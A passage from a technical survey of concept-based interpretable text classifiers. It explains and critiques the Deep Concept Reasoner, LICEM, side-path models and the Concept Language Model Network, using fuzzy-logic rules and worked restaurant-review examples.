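The operator α uses each concept's embedding to determine how that concept's score enters the calculation, and ⊕ combines the results in a way that does not depend on the order of the concepts. The result is a rule if ⊕ is a logical "and", or a linear equation if ⊕ is a sum.

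### "And", "or" and "not" for numbers between 0 and 1

Ordinary logic works with true and false, but concept scores lie in between. Fuzzy logic extends the logical operations to such numbers, called truth degrees. A t-norm extends "and". It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third, never falls when one of its inputs rises, and leaves a number unchanged when the other input is 1. A t-conorm extends "or" in the same way, except that it leaves a number unchanged when the other input is 0. The table shows two common versions.

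| Operation | Gödel logic | Product logic | 0.9 and 0.4 in Gödel logic | 0.9 and 0.4 in product logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | the smaller of x and y | x · y | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| x or y | the larger of x and y | x + y − x · y | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| not x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 0.1 for x = 0.9 | 0.1 for x = 0.9 |

Both versions agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1. They differ most in long rules. If a rule joins twenty concepts with "and" and all score 0.95, Gödel logic gives 0.95, while product logic gives 0.36 because it multiplies the scores. Every concept affects the product, whereas a Gödel "and" depends only on its lowest input. A reader can trace the Gödel result to one score, but changes to the others may have no effect. Barbiero and colleagues used Gödel logic in their experiments.

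Two more operations follow from these three. "If x then y" means "not x, or y". "x equals y" means that each implies the other.

### The Deep Concept Reasoner

For each class, the Deep Concept Reasoner has two small networks that process the concept embeddings one at a time. It builds and evaluates a rule in three steps:

1. **Role:** The first network gives each concept a number between 0 and 1. A 1 means that the concept appears plain in the rule, and a 0 means that it appears negated. The model then computes the truth degree of "role equals score". This is the score s for a plain concept and 1 − s for a negated one.
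2. **Relevance:** The second network gives each concept a relevance r between 0 and 1. The model replaces the truth degree ℓ from the first step by "not relevant, or ℓ", which in Gödel logic is the larger of 1 − r and ℓ. A completely irrelevant concept gets the value 1 and so has no influence on an "and".
3. **Conjunction:** The model joins all the values with "and".

In Gödel logic, the truth degree of the class is therefore

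ŷ = minⱼ max(1 − rⱼ, ℓⱼ).

Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule for bananas, "yellow and not round". The rule leaves out softness, which has a relevance of 0 because bananas can be soft or hard.

An invented review serves as an example: "Superb food. The room was loud, and our waiter was friendly but slow." The class is "positive review". The noise concept is "noisy room", so a high score means more noise, whereas in CEBaB a positive noise label means an acceptable noise level.

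| Concept | Score | Role | Truth degree after the role | Relevance | Value in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | plain | 0.9 | 0.9 | max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Noisy room | 0.7 | negated | 0.3 | 0.1 | max(0.9, 0.3) = 0.9 |
| Good service | 0.4 | plain | 0.4 | 0.2 | max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8 |

The lowest value is 0.8, so the class gets 0.8. Only the food has a relevance above 0.5, and after rounding the rule is "positive if the food is good".

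If the relevance of noise rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its value in the rule becomes max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3, and the truth degree of the class also becomes 0.3. The rounded rule is now "positive if the food is good and the room is not noisy", and the review no longer counts as positive. Product logic gives almost the same results, 0.74 before the change and 0.30 after. The prediction reverses even though the three concept scores stay the same, because an opaque network determines the relevance of noise.

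The first result, 0.8, is one minus the relevance of service, even though only food appears in the rule. If the food score rose to 1 or fell to 0.85, the class would still get 0.8.

### Whether the choice of rule needs an explanation

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the rules transparently represent the model's behaviour because the model executes them to make its predictions. A developer can trace an error to a wrong concept score or a poor selection of concepts. They claim this gives the user "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to class.

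The visible rule is useful because it gives people something more specific to dispute than a concept embedding model does. For example, a restaurant owner who sees that the second version of the rule takes the noise into account can object that this reviewer barely minded it.

However, the scores hardly limit what the rule can conclude. For any combination of scores that are exactly 0 or 1, the role network can make the rule true by giving every concept the role that matches its score, or false by giving one relevant concept the opposite role. The networks could therefore compute the class from the embeddings first and then produce a rule that leads to it, even though the rule itself is evaluated exactly.

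In an example from the preprint by De Santis and colleagues, a restaurant review begins "The food was great as usual, but it came so quickly" and goes on to say that the diners felt rushed. The rule model correctly classified it as positive, with the rule "good food and not good service". The rule is true of this review, but the negated role of "good service" merely repeats that concept's value, and poor service is not a reason to recommend a restaurant.

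A second version of the review adds a complaint about noise. The rule model generated "good food and not good service and not good noise" for this version and classified it as negative, although its label was still positive. An equation model with the same kind of embeddings gave food a weight of 1 in both versions, left out service and noise, and classified both correctly. Both explanations are easy to read, but neither includes a reason why the noise should or should not count.

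The path from the embeddings to the rule fits the description of a sidechannel in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025). Debot and Marra warn that predictions made with a sidechannel may rely on representations that people cannot interpret. Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. People can start from a rule to contest a single decision, but they can't use it to predict how the model will treat the next noisy restaurant, because the next review may get a different rule.

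### Short rules and rules for a whole class

A rule with thirty conditions would be hard to read, so Barbiero and colleagues make the concepts compete for relevance. The relevance network first produces an unbounded number for each concept. A softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, so one concept can gain only at the expense of the others. With γⱼ as the natural logarithm of concept j's share and γ̄ as the average of these logarithms, the relevance is

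rⱼ = σ(γⱼ − τ · γ̄),

where σ is the sigmoid. The user sets τ, and a lower value gives simpler rules. If three concepts have equal shares of one third, each logarithm is −1.10. The relevance of each concept is then 0.50 with τ at 1, 0.27 with τ at 0.1, and above 0.99 with τ at 10.

In the restaurant example, competition would lower the relevance of food and service as the relevance of noise rises. The class would still get 0.3, because lowering a concept's relevance can only raise its value in the rule.

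Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 for most of their experiments. Under their formula, this makes every concept almost fully relevant when there are only two or three, which effectively turns the selection off. The average rule lengths on the three synthetic datasets are consistent with this, since the rules there always include every concept. On photographs of faces, the average rule had only one concept, which is unexpected given the formula at that setting.

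The method describes a whole class by collecting the rules generated for the training examples, rounding them to ordinary logic and joining them with "or". The combined formula can misrepresent the model. Suppose two reviews have the same concept scores, which indicate good food and a noisy room. The first gets the rule "good food", which is true, and the second gets "good food and not noisy room", which is false. The combined formula is "good food, or good food and not noisy room", which simplifies to "good food". It classifies both reviews as positive, although the model classified only the first as positive. No formula that uses only the concept scores could reproduce both decisions, because the two reviews have identical scores.

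Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. They add that rules can become complex when many concepts are needed to separate two classes, and that the method needs concept embeddings, which require either concept labels or a good way to discover concepts.

### Results on synthetic data, images and molecules

Barbiero and colleagues tested the Deep Concept Reasoner on six datasets, none of which contains text. Three are the XOR, Trigonometric and Dot tasks, also used to test Concept Embedding Models. The other three are datasets of celebrity faces, molecules and pairs of handwritten digits.

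They used ROC-AUC to compare it with logistic regression and decision trees that received only concept scores. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. The improvement reached about 25% and was largest on the faces and on Dot, where the embeddings contain information that the scores lack. That information can affect the prediction only through the choice of rule.

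On Dot, two inputs can have the same true concept values but different labels. The generated rules always use both concepts, so the model can only separate these inputs by changing a concept's role, for example from "A and B" to "A and not B". The evaluation is correct both times, but the rules do not show why the role changed.

On the face images, the models were trained on the three most frequent attributes and tested on the third, fourth and fifth. The Deep Concept Reasoner can accept new concepts because it applies the same role and relevance networks to every embedding. The other models need a fixed list of concepts, so Barbiero and colleagues filled in the missing values with zeros, and the interpretable models among them did little better than chance. Barbiero and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the embeddings contain correlations between attributes. This makes the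 Deep Concept Reasoner more robust to a changed concept list, but also lets it classify with concepts it never learned to use.

The method also recovered the known rules for XOR, where the label is true if exactly one of two concepts is true, by generating the four correct combinations. Even these rules depend on leakage between concepts, because the role network processes one embedding at a time. For the class "exactly one is true", each concept needs a plain role when it alone is true. If each embedding described only its own concept, both concepts would also get plain roles when both are true. The rule "first and second" would then be true for an input that does not belong to the class. At least one embedding must therefore contain information about the other concept.

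In the Trigonometric task, the label is defined by only two of the three hidden numbers, so a well-chosen rule would omit the third concept. Yet the reference rules and the generated ones both join all three. The error rates reported for the recovered rules, at most 0.02%, measure how often a rounded rule disagrees with the unrounded one, so a rule can have a low error rate and still be wrong.

The strongest evidence for the rules comes from the handwritten digits. Each example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, with no labels for the individual digits. The model has ten concepts per image, one for each possible digit. It predicted 97.4% of the sums correctly, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems given the rules of addition in advance. From 10,000 training examples, it generated rules for all 100 pairs of digits, and each correct rule appeared at least 72 times.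 The only false rule, that 3 and 6 make 8, appeared once.

In this task, the two digits determine the sum completely, so the embeddings add nothing useful once the concepts are right. Barbiero and colleagues also had to prevent the network from encoding the digits in the embeddings and leaving the scores meaningless. They forced it to choose one definite digit per image and added a second label predictor that receives only the scores and has its own label loss. The rule format alone evidently did not ensure that the model used its concept scores properly.

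The rules can be long when the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. For this task, an algorithm derived 30 concepts by clustering the internal values of a trained network. The rules contained 13.6 of these concepts on average, whereas decision-tree rules contained 4.8. Many of the rules for harmful molecules included phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination. This is encouraging, but there were no known rules to compare them with.

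Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. In the following table, lower values mean more stable explanations. LIME explains a separate opaque model's predictions after the model makes them, and one can extract local rules from the ReLU network.

| Data | Deep Concept Reasoner | LIME | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0.939 |
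| Trigonometric | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.110 |
| Dot | 0.165 | 0.592 | 0.148 |
| Molecules | 0.000 | 1.900 | 0.995 |

The generated rules were less stable on Dot, the dataset where the embeddings matter most. The test also excludes every change that alters the prediction, so it can't detect the problem in the restaurant example, where a small change to the text might change whether noise is relevant, and so change the predicted class.

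### Rules that people can inspect in advance

Logic Explained Networks, an earlier design, give each class a single formula for all inputs. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) describes these formulas as being in disjunctive normal form, meaning several "and" clauses joined by "or". For restaurants, a formula might be "positive if the food and the service are good, or if the food is good and the room is not noisy". The inputs can be concept scores or, as *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) notes, ordinary input features rescaled to between 0 and 1 and treated as logical statements. Jain and colleagues applied Logic Explained Networks to text in 2022, a year before the Deep Concept Reasoner.

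A single formula lets a reader work out in advance how the model will treat a combination of concepts, but it can't adapt to a reviewer who doesn't mind noise. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) proposes a compromise, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which learns a limited set of rules during training. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, and the model evaluates it on the concept scores. Users can read all the rules before the model classifies anything.

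They can also check properties of the set automatically. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) explains how to include the neural selection in such a check. Each possible selection ("the model selects rule 1", "the model selects rule 2" and so on) becomes an additional true-or-false statement, and no two of these statements can be true together. A standard verification program can then test a requirement for every possible selection, for example that the model never predicts "white wings" or "pigeon" when it predicts "black wings".

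Suppose the fixed set of rules for positive reviews contains only "good food" and "good food and not noisy room". A developer can prove that no review with bad food will count as positive, whichever rule the network selects. But the opaque network's selection still determines whether a review with good food and a noisy room counts as positive, because it satisfies only the first rule.

### An equation for each text

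De Santis and colleagues developed the equation version further in their 2025 article, under the name Linearly Interpretable Concept Embedding Model (LICEM). For class i, it computes

ŷᵢ = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ + bᵢ),

where σ is a sigmoid if there are two classes and a softmax if there are more. This looks like the label predictor of an ordinary bottleneck, but the weights and the bias are new for every text. One network computes a concept's weights from that concept's embedding. Another computes the biases from all the embeddings together. The explanation is a bar chart of the products wᵢⱼ · sⱼ for the predicted class.

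With a linear label predictor on concept embeddings, each concept's influence also varies from text to text, but readers cannot see it in the vectors. LICEM shows this influence as a weight.

The main example is a review of a drug that worked but had side effects, which the patient says most other medications cause too. An ordinary bottleneck gives side effects the same large negative weight in every review, so it predicts that this review is negative. LICEM gives them a small weight here and correctly predicts that the review is positive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "effective" scores 0.9 and "side effects" 0.8, and the fixed weights are 2 and −3. The sum is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, which the sigmoid turns into a 35% probability of a positive review. If LICEM changes the second weight to −0.3, the sum is 1.8 − 0.24 = 1.56, and the probability is 83%.

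The side effect example is a good argument for weights that depend on the text. The review shows how much the side effect matters, and a reader can find the sentence that justifies the small weight. But such weights can also mislead. If a restaurant reviewer resents the bill, the network might lower the weight of "good food", and the chart would show the lower rating as a result of food mattering less. The chart does not show which part of the text led to a weight, so the reader has to guess whether the weight is justified.

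Changing the bias is an even easier way to reach the same sum. In the drug example, the weight of side effects could stay at −3 while the bias rises from 0 to 2.16. The sum would again be 1.56, but the explanation would now be that something outside the two concepts made the review positive.

De Santis and colleagues add two penalties to the concept and label losses. One grows with the absolute size of the weights and should drive many of them to zero, which keeps the equations short. The other discourages large biases so that the model doesn't rely on them too much. Both penalties have a coefficient of only one millionth. For example, if a bias of 3 turns an undecided two-class prediction into a confident, correct one, the label loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. The label loss has a coefficient of 0.5, so this reduces the total loss by 0.32, while the penalty for that bias adds less than 0.00001.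 The sparsity analysis that De Santis and colleagues refer to compares the number of active concepts with the number in the human labels, but does not count the nonzero weights.

The equation also depends on the bias whenever concepts are absent. A concept with a score of 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The CEBaB concepts in these experiments are positive ones such as "good food" and "good service", so a review that describes terrible food should score close to 0 on "good food", and that concept should contribute little. If all four scores are 0, the bias alone determines the class. De Santis and colleagues give this case as the reason for including a bias. An ordinary bottleneck uses the same bias for every text, so all reviews with four zeros get the same prediction. LICEM generates a bias for each text, so two such reviews can get different predictions even though both charts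 would show four empty bars.

### Yes-or-no concepts from a language model

LICEM needs a language model to encode the text. De Santis and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, without further training. They prompted it to express the text's meaning in one word and took the 4,096 numbers it computed at that point as the text's vector.

The same model can also provide the concepts. In Self-LICEM, the self-generated version, Mixtral outputs yes or no for whether each concept is present, and a 1 or 0 replaces the concept score. This removes the need for human concept labels and for training a concept encoder. Only the concept embeddings and the networks for the weights and biases still need training, using the label loss and the two penalties.

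This makes the concept values more trustworthy in one respect, because the label loss cannot change Mixtral's answers. But it also weakens the connection between a concept's name and its weight. No concept label trains the embedding for "good food", so only its position in the equation links it to food. The weight computed from it can depend on anything in the review that helps predict the rating.

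In the two English collections, Mixtral's answers matched the human concept labels better than the scores from LICEM's trained encoder did, with an F1 of 84.1 against 75.5 on CEBaB and 83.0 against 80.8 on the drug reviews. Mixtral did worse than the encoder on a collection of Italian comments on videos and advertisements, with an F1 of 64.3 against 76.4. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the language is the reason.

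LICEM's label accuracy hardly changed with the quality of the concept scores. On CEBaB, Mixtral's concept scores were almost nine points better than the trained ones, yet label accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Label accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the Italian comments, where Mixtral's scores were twelve points worse. If the concept scores determined the predictions, one would expect accuracy to follow their quality more closely.

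A follow-up paper, *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis et al., 2025), kept a separate linear combination for each input but used concepts discovered without labels.

### Accuracy on text

The table below shows test accuracy in percent with human concept labels. All models use Mixtral's text vector, and the rule model is the Deep Concept Reasoner.

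| Model | CEBaB | Italian comments | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 88.8 | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| Scalar bottleneck, linear | 71.4 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Scalar bottleneck, decision tree | 77.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 |
| Scalar bottleneck, XGBoost (many trees) | 83.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 89.6 | 83.3 | 66.8 |
| Rule model | 88.1 | 82.0 | 65.4 |
| LICEM | 89.9 | 83.5 | 66.8 |

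The three models with concept embeddings are within two points of one another and perform about as well as the network without concepts, or better. Generating a rule or an equation therefore does not lower accuracy much compared with using the embeddings directly.

The gap between these models and the scalar bottlenecks is much larger, but it overstates what a scalar bottleneck loses. The scalar models tested here compress each text into ten numbers before scoring the concepts, whereas the embedding models use 768 numbers for each concept. The linear scalar model also recognised the concepts less well, with an F1 score of 64.3 on CEBaB, and its accuracy varied by seven to ten points between runs. De Santis and colleagues describe the drug task as binary, but an accuracy of 34.6% would be worse than guessing on a binary task, so either the training failed or the task had more than two classes.

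The results with Mixtral's answers in place of the trained scores support this suspicion. The linear scalar bottleneck reached 82.7% on CEBaB, 77.2% on the Italian comments and 47.4% on the drug reviews. Its gap to LICEM on CEBaB shrank from 18 points to seven. Here, yes-or-no values gave better predictions than poorly trained soft scores. On the drug reviews, however, even the best scalar models reached only 53.3% with Mixtral's answers, almost 13 points behind LICEM. This gap is plausible because the drug reviews have only two concepts, "effectiveness" and "side effects".

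The small differences between rules and equations are less reliable. In the 2024 preprint, the rule model scored higher than the equation model on the Italian comments (76.3% against 73.3%) and the drug reviews (65.4% against 63.3%). In the 2025 article, the equation model scored higher on both. In the preprint, the weights had to lie between −1 and 1, and training did not penalize weights or biases. Both conditions changed in the article, which may have helped the equations. But the Concept Embedding Model also improved on the Italian comments, from 77.0% to 83.3%, so something else in the experiment must have changed.

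The results also depend on the encoder. With a fine-tuned BERT instead of Mixtral, LICEM scored 87.9% on CEBaB and the rule model 86.6%, while the Concept Embedding Model and the network without concepts both scored 90.7%, so LICEM's readable equation lowered the score by almost three points.

### Four concepts for 77 classes

De Santis and colleagues also tested five collections without human concept labels. A language model proposed four to six concepts for each collection. The table gives accuracy in percent when Mixtral answers the concept questions.

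| Data | Concepts | Classes | Network without concepts | Scalar bottleneck, linear | Concept Embedding Model | Rule model | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about depression | 6 | 2 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 4 | 2 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| TREC-50 (types of question) | 6 | 50 | 86.3 | 45.7 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Banking-77 (customer queries) | 4 | 77 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
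| CLINC-OOS (user requests) | 4 | 151 | 85.1 | 12.4 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.9 |

LICEM scores about the same as the network without concepts on the first two collections, but six points lower on TREC-50 and eight points lower on CLINC-OOS. On the film reviews, asking Mixtral directly whether the review is positive gave 95.1%, well above every model in the table.

The four concepts for Banking-77 are whether a query mentions a transaction, describes a problem, refers to an account, and asks for help or clarification. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations. A label predictor with fixed weights assigns the same class to every query with the same combination, so it can recognise at most 16 of the 77 classes. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 21%. The linear predictor reached 7.9% and a decision tree 8.3%.

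LICEM classified 89.3% of the queries correctly from the same four answers. The remaining information must come from the weights and biases. For every query, the networks generate 77 equations, each with four weights and one bias, for a total of 385 numbers. When only one answer is "yes", its 77 weights are enough to rank all the classes, and the biases can do the same when all four answers are "no". A query about a new card that has not arrived and one about a transfer that has not arrived may well get the same four answers. LICEM can still classify them differently, but a chart of the four concepts does not show how.

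The rule model has the same problem, since it reached 88.6% with the same answers. When the models used Mixtral's answers directly, the gap between the rule model and LICEM almost disappeared. When they had to learn scores from those answers, the rule model reached only 39.0% on Banking-77 and LICEM 86.7%, although the form of the rules was the same. The simplicity of a weighted sum, to which De Santis and colleagues attribute LICEM's advantage, therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rules can express the distinctions, but they seem to be harder to train on uncertain scores.

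De Santis and colleagues support their reading of the equations with interventions, a causal measure and a user study. They also state several limits. Explanations can become overwhelming when there are many concepts or fine-grained classes, and a linear equation may not represent interactions between concepts. The self-generated version depends on how well the language model recognises concepts, which can vary with the subject and the wording of the prompt. Predictions can also be biased, despite the penalties, when a text lacks clear signs of any concept.

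A longer list of concepts would make Banking-77 a fairer test. Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 combinations, enough in principle to distinguish 77 classes. The concepts would have to be much more specific, such as "asks about a card that has not arrived", and many would nearly restate a class. Restaurant reviews have less need for a long list of specific concepts, because food, service, ambiance and noise already account for much of a rating.

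## Predictions that also read the text directly: side paths and the Concept Language Model Network

LICEM and the Deep Concept Reasoner admit extra information from a text through the weights of an equation or the choice of a rule. Other models let it in openly. Their label predictor f receives the concept scores g(x) and, next to them, something else computed from the text, h(x):

ŷ = f(g(x), h(x)).

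The second input is a side path. Researchers also call it a side channel, a residual or a bypass.

### Why designers add a side path

Concept lists are rarely complete, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that restricting the label predictor to an incomplete list can greatly reduce accuracy. A side path recovers that accuracy without anyone having to identify or label the missing concepts.

The restaurant equation shows the drawback of a side path. With the service score corrected, the lobster review came to 3.71 stars. Suppose the diner adds a complaint about the bill, and a side path contributes −1.5 stars. The rating drops to 2.21, which may well be right, but the explanation now includes a −1.5 term that doesn't correspond to any named concept.

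That entry would do limited harm if it covered only the bill. But h is computed from the whole review, and training rewards anything that helps predict the rating, including the food and the service. If h also captures the quality of the service, the weight of the named service concept can shrink, and correcting that concept then changes the predicted rating very little. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) report that a residual side path improves predictions from an incomplete concept set but introduces leakage, and they propose three ways to reduce it. CT-CBM instead drops its side path once the concept set is large enough.

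### A side path that users can switch off

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez start from hard concept values and restore the missing information through a narrow side path of extra yes-or-no values that nobody labels. Their experiments use 20 or 100 of these values. The encoder learns to set them in whatever way helps predict the label. One might come to mean "resents the bill", but it would have no name.

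Users can choose for each prediction whether the model uses these values. The label predictor needs them as inputs, so when they are turned off, a small second network estimates from the concepts alone how likely each combination of extra values is, and the model averages its predictions weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one in five reviewers who praise the food, service, room and quiet also resents the bill, and the model gives five stars a probability of 0.1 when the reviewer resents the bill and 0.8 otherwise. With the side path on, each such review gets one of these two probabilities. With it off, they all get 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66.

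The same network lets Havasi and colleagues estimate how complete a concept set is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

The numerator is the information that the concepts provide about the label, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the full input provide together. If the concepts remove 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the rating, and the concepts and the text together remove 1.6 bits, C is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

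They tested the design on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets are complete, so the researchers trained models without some groups of concepts. The side path raised accuracy to about the level of a leaky, jointly trained bottleneck. With the side path turned off, the model was as accurate as one trained without it.

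Koh and colleagues had worried that a side path could encode the label and so make interventions useless. In the hospital data, corrections worked as well in models with a side path and missing concepts as in a model trained on all the concepts. In the bird data, they worked less well with only one or two groups of concepts, but with a few more groups they worked as well.

Hard values lose accuracy when concepts are missing, but also because an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, without using the fact that, say, fur and scales exclude each other. A side path therefore isn't always the right repair. Havasi and colleagues also built an encoder that predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. With all 112 bird concepts and no side path, it raised the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%, and label accuracy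 from 79.5% to 81.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best leaky bottleneck.

### Measuring how far predictions rely on the side path

Debot and Marra compare two predictions for each input. The first uses the side path as usual. For the second, they replace the side path's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so that the input can affect the label only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree.

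Suppose the side path in the restaurant model contributes −0.2 stars on average. The lobster review with the complaint about the bill gets 2.21 stars by default and 3.71 − 0.2 = 3.51 when this average replaces the side path's contribution. These round to two and four stars, so the predictions disagree. For a review with the same concept scores and no complaint, the side path might contribute 0. The two results are 3.71 and 3.51, which both round to four. Over these two reviews, the SIS is 50%.

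People can understand the SIS without knowing information theory, but they need a baseline to interpret it. Suppose a model ignores its concepts and calls 70% of reviews positive. Without the side path, it gives every review the same answer. If that answer is "positive", its SIS is 70%, even though its predictions depend entirely on the side path. The SIS also counts only changes of label, so a side path can move a rating from 4.4 to 3.6 stars without affecting the score.

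The SIS also has a margin of error, because researchers estimate it from a test set. As an example, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs. The inequality they use gives a wider interval, about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval as narrow as theirs would take about 4,600 inputs.

They trained five designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits. The concepts for the photographs do not fully determine the labels ("male", "young" and "attractive"), while the concepts for the digits fully determine their sum. All five used rounded concept values, and the label loss could not change the concept scores, so the results mostly reflect the side path rather than leakage through the scores.

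| Model | What the side path carries | Final calculation | What the model can express with the side path off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | A vector | Neural network | Any function of the concepts |
| Linear Residual Model | A vector | Linear layer | Weighted sums |
| Concept Embedding Model | Two vectors per concept | Neural network | Any function of the concepts |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | The role and relevance of each concept | Fuzzy rule | About as much as a weighted sum |
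| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | The choice of one learned rule | That rule | More with more rules |

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. On the digits, even the two designs with a neural network at the end relied on the side path, although they could have computed every sum from the concepts.

To reduce this reliance, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two predictions. If the default prediction gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and the prediction without the side path gives it 0.5, one common measure of the difference is 0.3. The developer chooses how heavily the penalty counts. On the photographs, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, only 0.19 points below the most accurate one trained without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers from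 the side path, but with it they belonged to concepts such as gray hair, which made the equation far more readable. Earlier methods that encourage a model to use its concepts, such as switching off the side path at random during training, raised the SIS less.

The digits were harder for the three models with a readable final step, which were accurate only when they depended completely on the side path. The Memory Reasoner should have been able to do better with enough rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost completely independent of the side path.

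For the Deep Concept Reasoner, they count the generated rule as the side path. Suppose all five concepts are true for some input, and the model generates the rule "first and second and third and fourth and fifth". That rule is true, but so are the shorter rule "first and second" and a rule with no conditions. Nothing explains why the model generated one rather than another, and if it generates the rule with no conditions, the concepts play no part in the prediction. This is a fair complaint, but the score can be too harsh here. In Barbiero and colleagues' experiment with digits, nearly all the generated rules stated correct sums. A person can check that a 3 and a 6 make 9, even if the network that picked the rule is opaque, but this doesn't raise the model's SIS.

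Debot and Marra also disagree with Havasi and colleagues about what makes a side path acceptable. A model can respond well to corrected concepts and still base much of its answer on the side path, so successful interventions don't show that it relies little on that path. A completeness of 1 doesn't show this either. Even if the concepts contain everything relevant, the side path can repeat that information in unreadable form, and a linear layer can give all its weight to the copy, so the concepts would not explain the prediction. Trying to keep concept information out of the side path doesn't ensure low reliance, because the model can still use other unnamed information. It can also lower accuracy needlessly in a model that uses the side path only to choose a rule.

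These experiments used only images, and Debot and Marra leave language to future work. An obvious candidate for their method is a text model whose final classifier receives the text's features directly.

### How the Concept Language Model Network is built

Yibo Yang designed the Concept Language Model Network, or *CLMN*, to keep the accuracy of an ordinary text classifier and add concepts and logical rules. Yang objects that Tan and colleagues place the concept layer before the label, which loses information from the text, and that their model leaves the relation between concepts and label unclear. The network processes a review as follows:

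1. A language model such as BERT turns the review into a vector of text features.
2. A concept layer gives each concept three probabilities, for positive, negative and unknown.
3. For each concept, the model mixes an active and an inactive vector according to a single score, as a Concept Embedding Model does.
4. The final classifier receives the text features joined to all the mixed vectors, and predicts the star rating from them.
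5. A separate rule branch receives only the mixed vectors. For each star rating, it computes how true a logical rule for that rating is.

The reported rating comes from step 4 alone. That step receives the text features directly, so the classifier could ignore the concept vectors and behave like BERT without them. The model computes the concept vectors from the text features, so they add no new information about the review. If they improve the rating, the improvement must come from training on concept labels or from the extra layers.

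Steps 2 and 3 do not fit together well. The concept layer has three states, but only two of them have vectors, and none of the printed formulas connects the three probabilities with the score that mixes the vectors. If a review never mentions the noise, the concept layer can give "unknown" a high probability. The embedding has no vector for this state, so the closest available representation is probably an equal mix of the vectors for good and bad noise.

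Training minimises the sum

L = L_label + 100 · L_concept + 10 · L_rule.

L_label and L_rule each compare a prediction with the true star rating. L_rule should use the rule branch's prediction, as it does in one of the paper's formulas. The formula for the total loss instead uses the final classifier's prediction in both terms, which would leave the rule branch untrained. This is presumably a mistake in the formula, because the branch's accuracy rises steeply when L_rule is included.

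### A rule without concept scores

For each class, the rule branch computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from a concept's mixed vector. Polarity is meant to be high if the concept speaks for the class and low if it speaks against it. Relevance is meant to express how much the concept matters. Polarity therefore corresponds to the role in the Deep Concept Reasoner. The truth degree of class j is

ŷⱼ = minₛ max(1 − polarityₛⱼ, relevanceₛⱼ),

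where s runs over the concepts.

The Deep Concept Reasoner also takes a minimum over concepts, but each concept's value is max(1 − relevance, ℓ), where ℓ is the concept score, or one minus that score if the concept is negated. CLMN's formula uses polarity in place of relevance and relevance in place of ℓ, and it omits the concept score.

The review with superb food, a loud room and a friendly but slow waiter shows the difference for the class "positive review". The numbers come from the version in which the noise matters.

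| Concept | Score | Role or polarity | Relevance | Value in the Deep Concept Reasoner | Value in CLMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9 | max(0, 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Noisy room | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3 | max(1, 0.9) = 1 |
| Good service | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8 | max(0, 0.2) = 0.2 |
| **Class (lowest value)** | | | | **0.3** | **0.2** |

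Both models reject the class, but for different reasons. The Deep Concept Reasoner negates the noise concept and, because the room was noisy, gives the class 0.3. In CLMN, a polarity of 0 sets the value of the noise concept to 1, so it has no effect on the minimum, however relevant it is. The service concept determines the result instead, because its relevance is so low.

Suppose the room was quiet and somebody corrects the noise score to 0.1. With the role and relevance unchanged, the Deep Concept Reasoner raises its result for the class to 0.8. CLMN's result stays at 0.2, and would stay there even if all three scores changed. A score can affect CLMN's rule only by helping to mix the vector from which the branch computes polarity and relevance, and a reader can't trace that effect.

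As an "if-then" statement, CLMN's rule is that if any concept counts in favor of the class, then that concept is relevant to the class. The rule describes the branch's own settings and leaves out facts such as whether the food was good.

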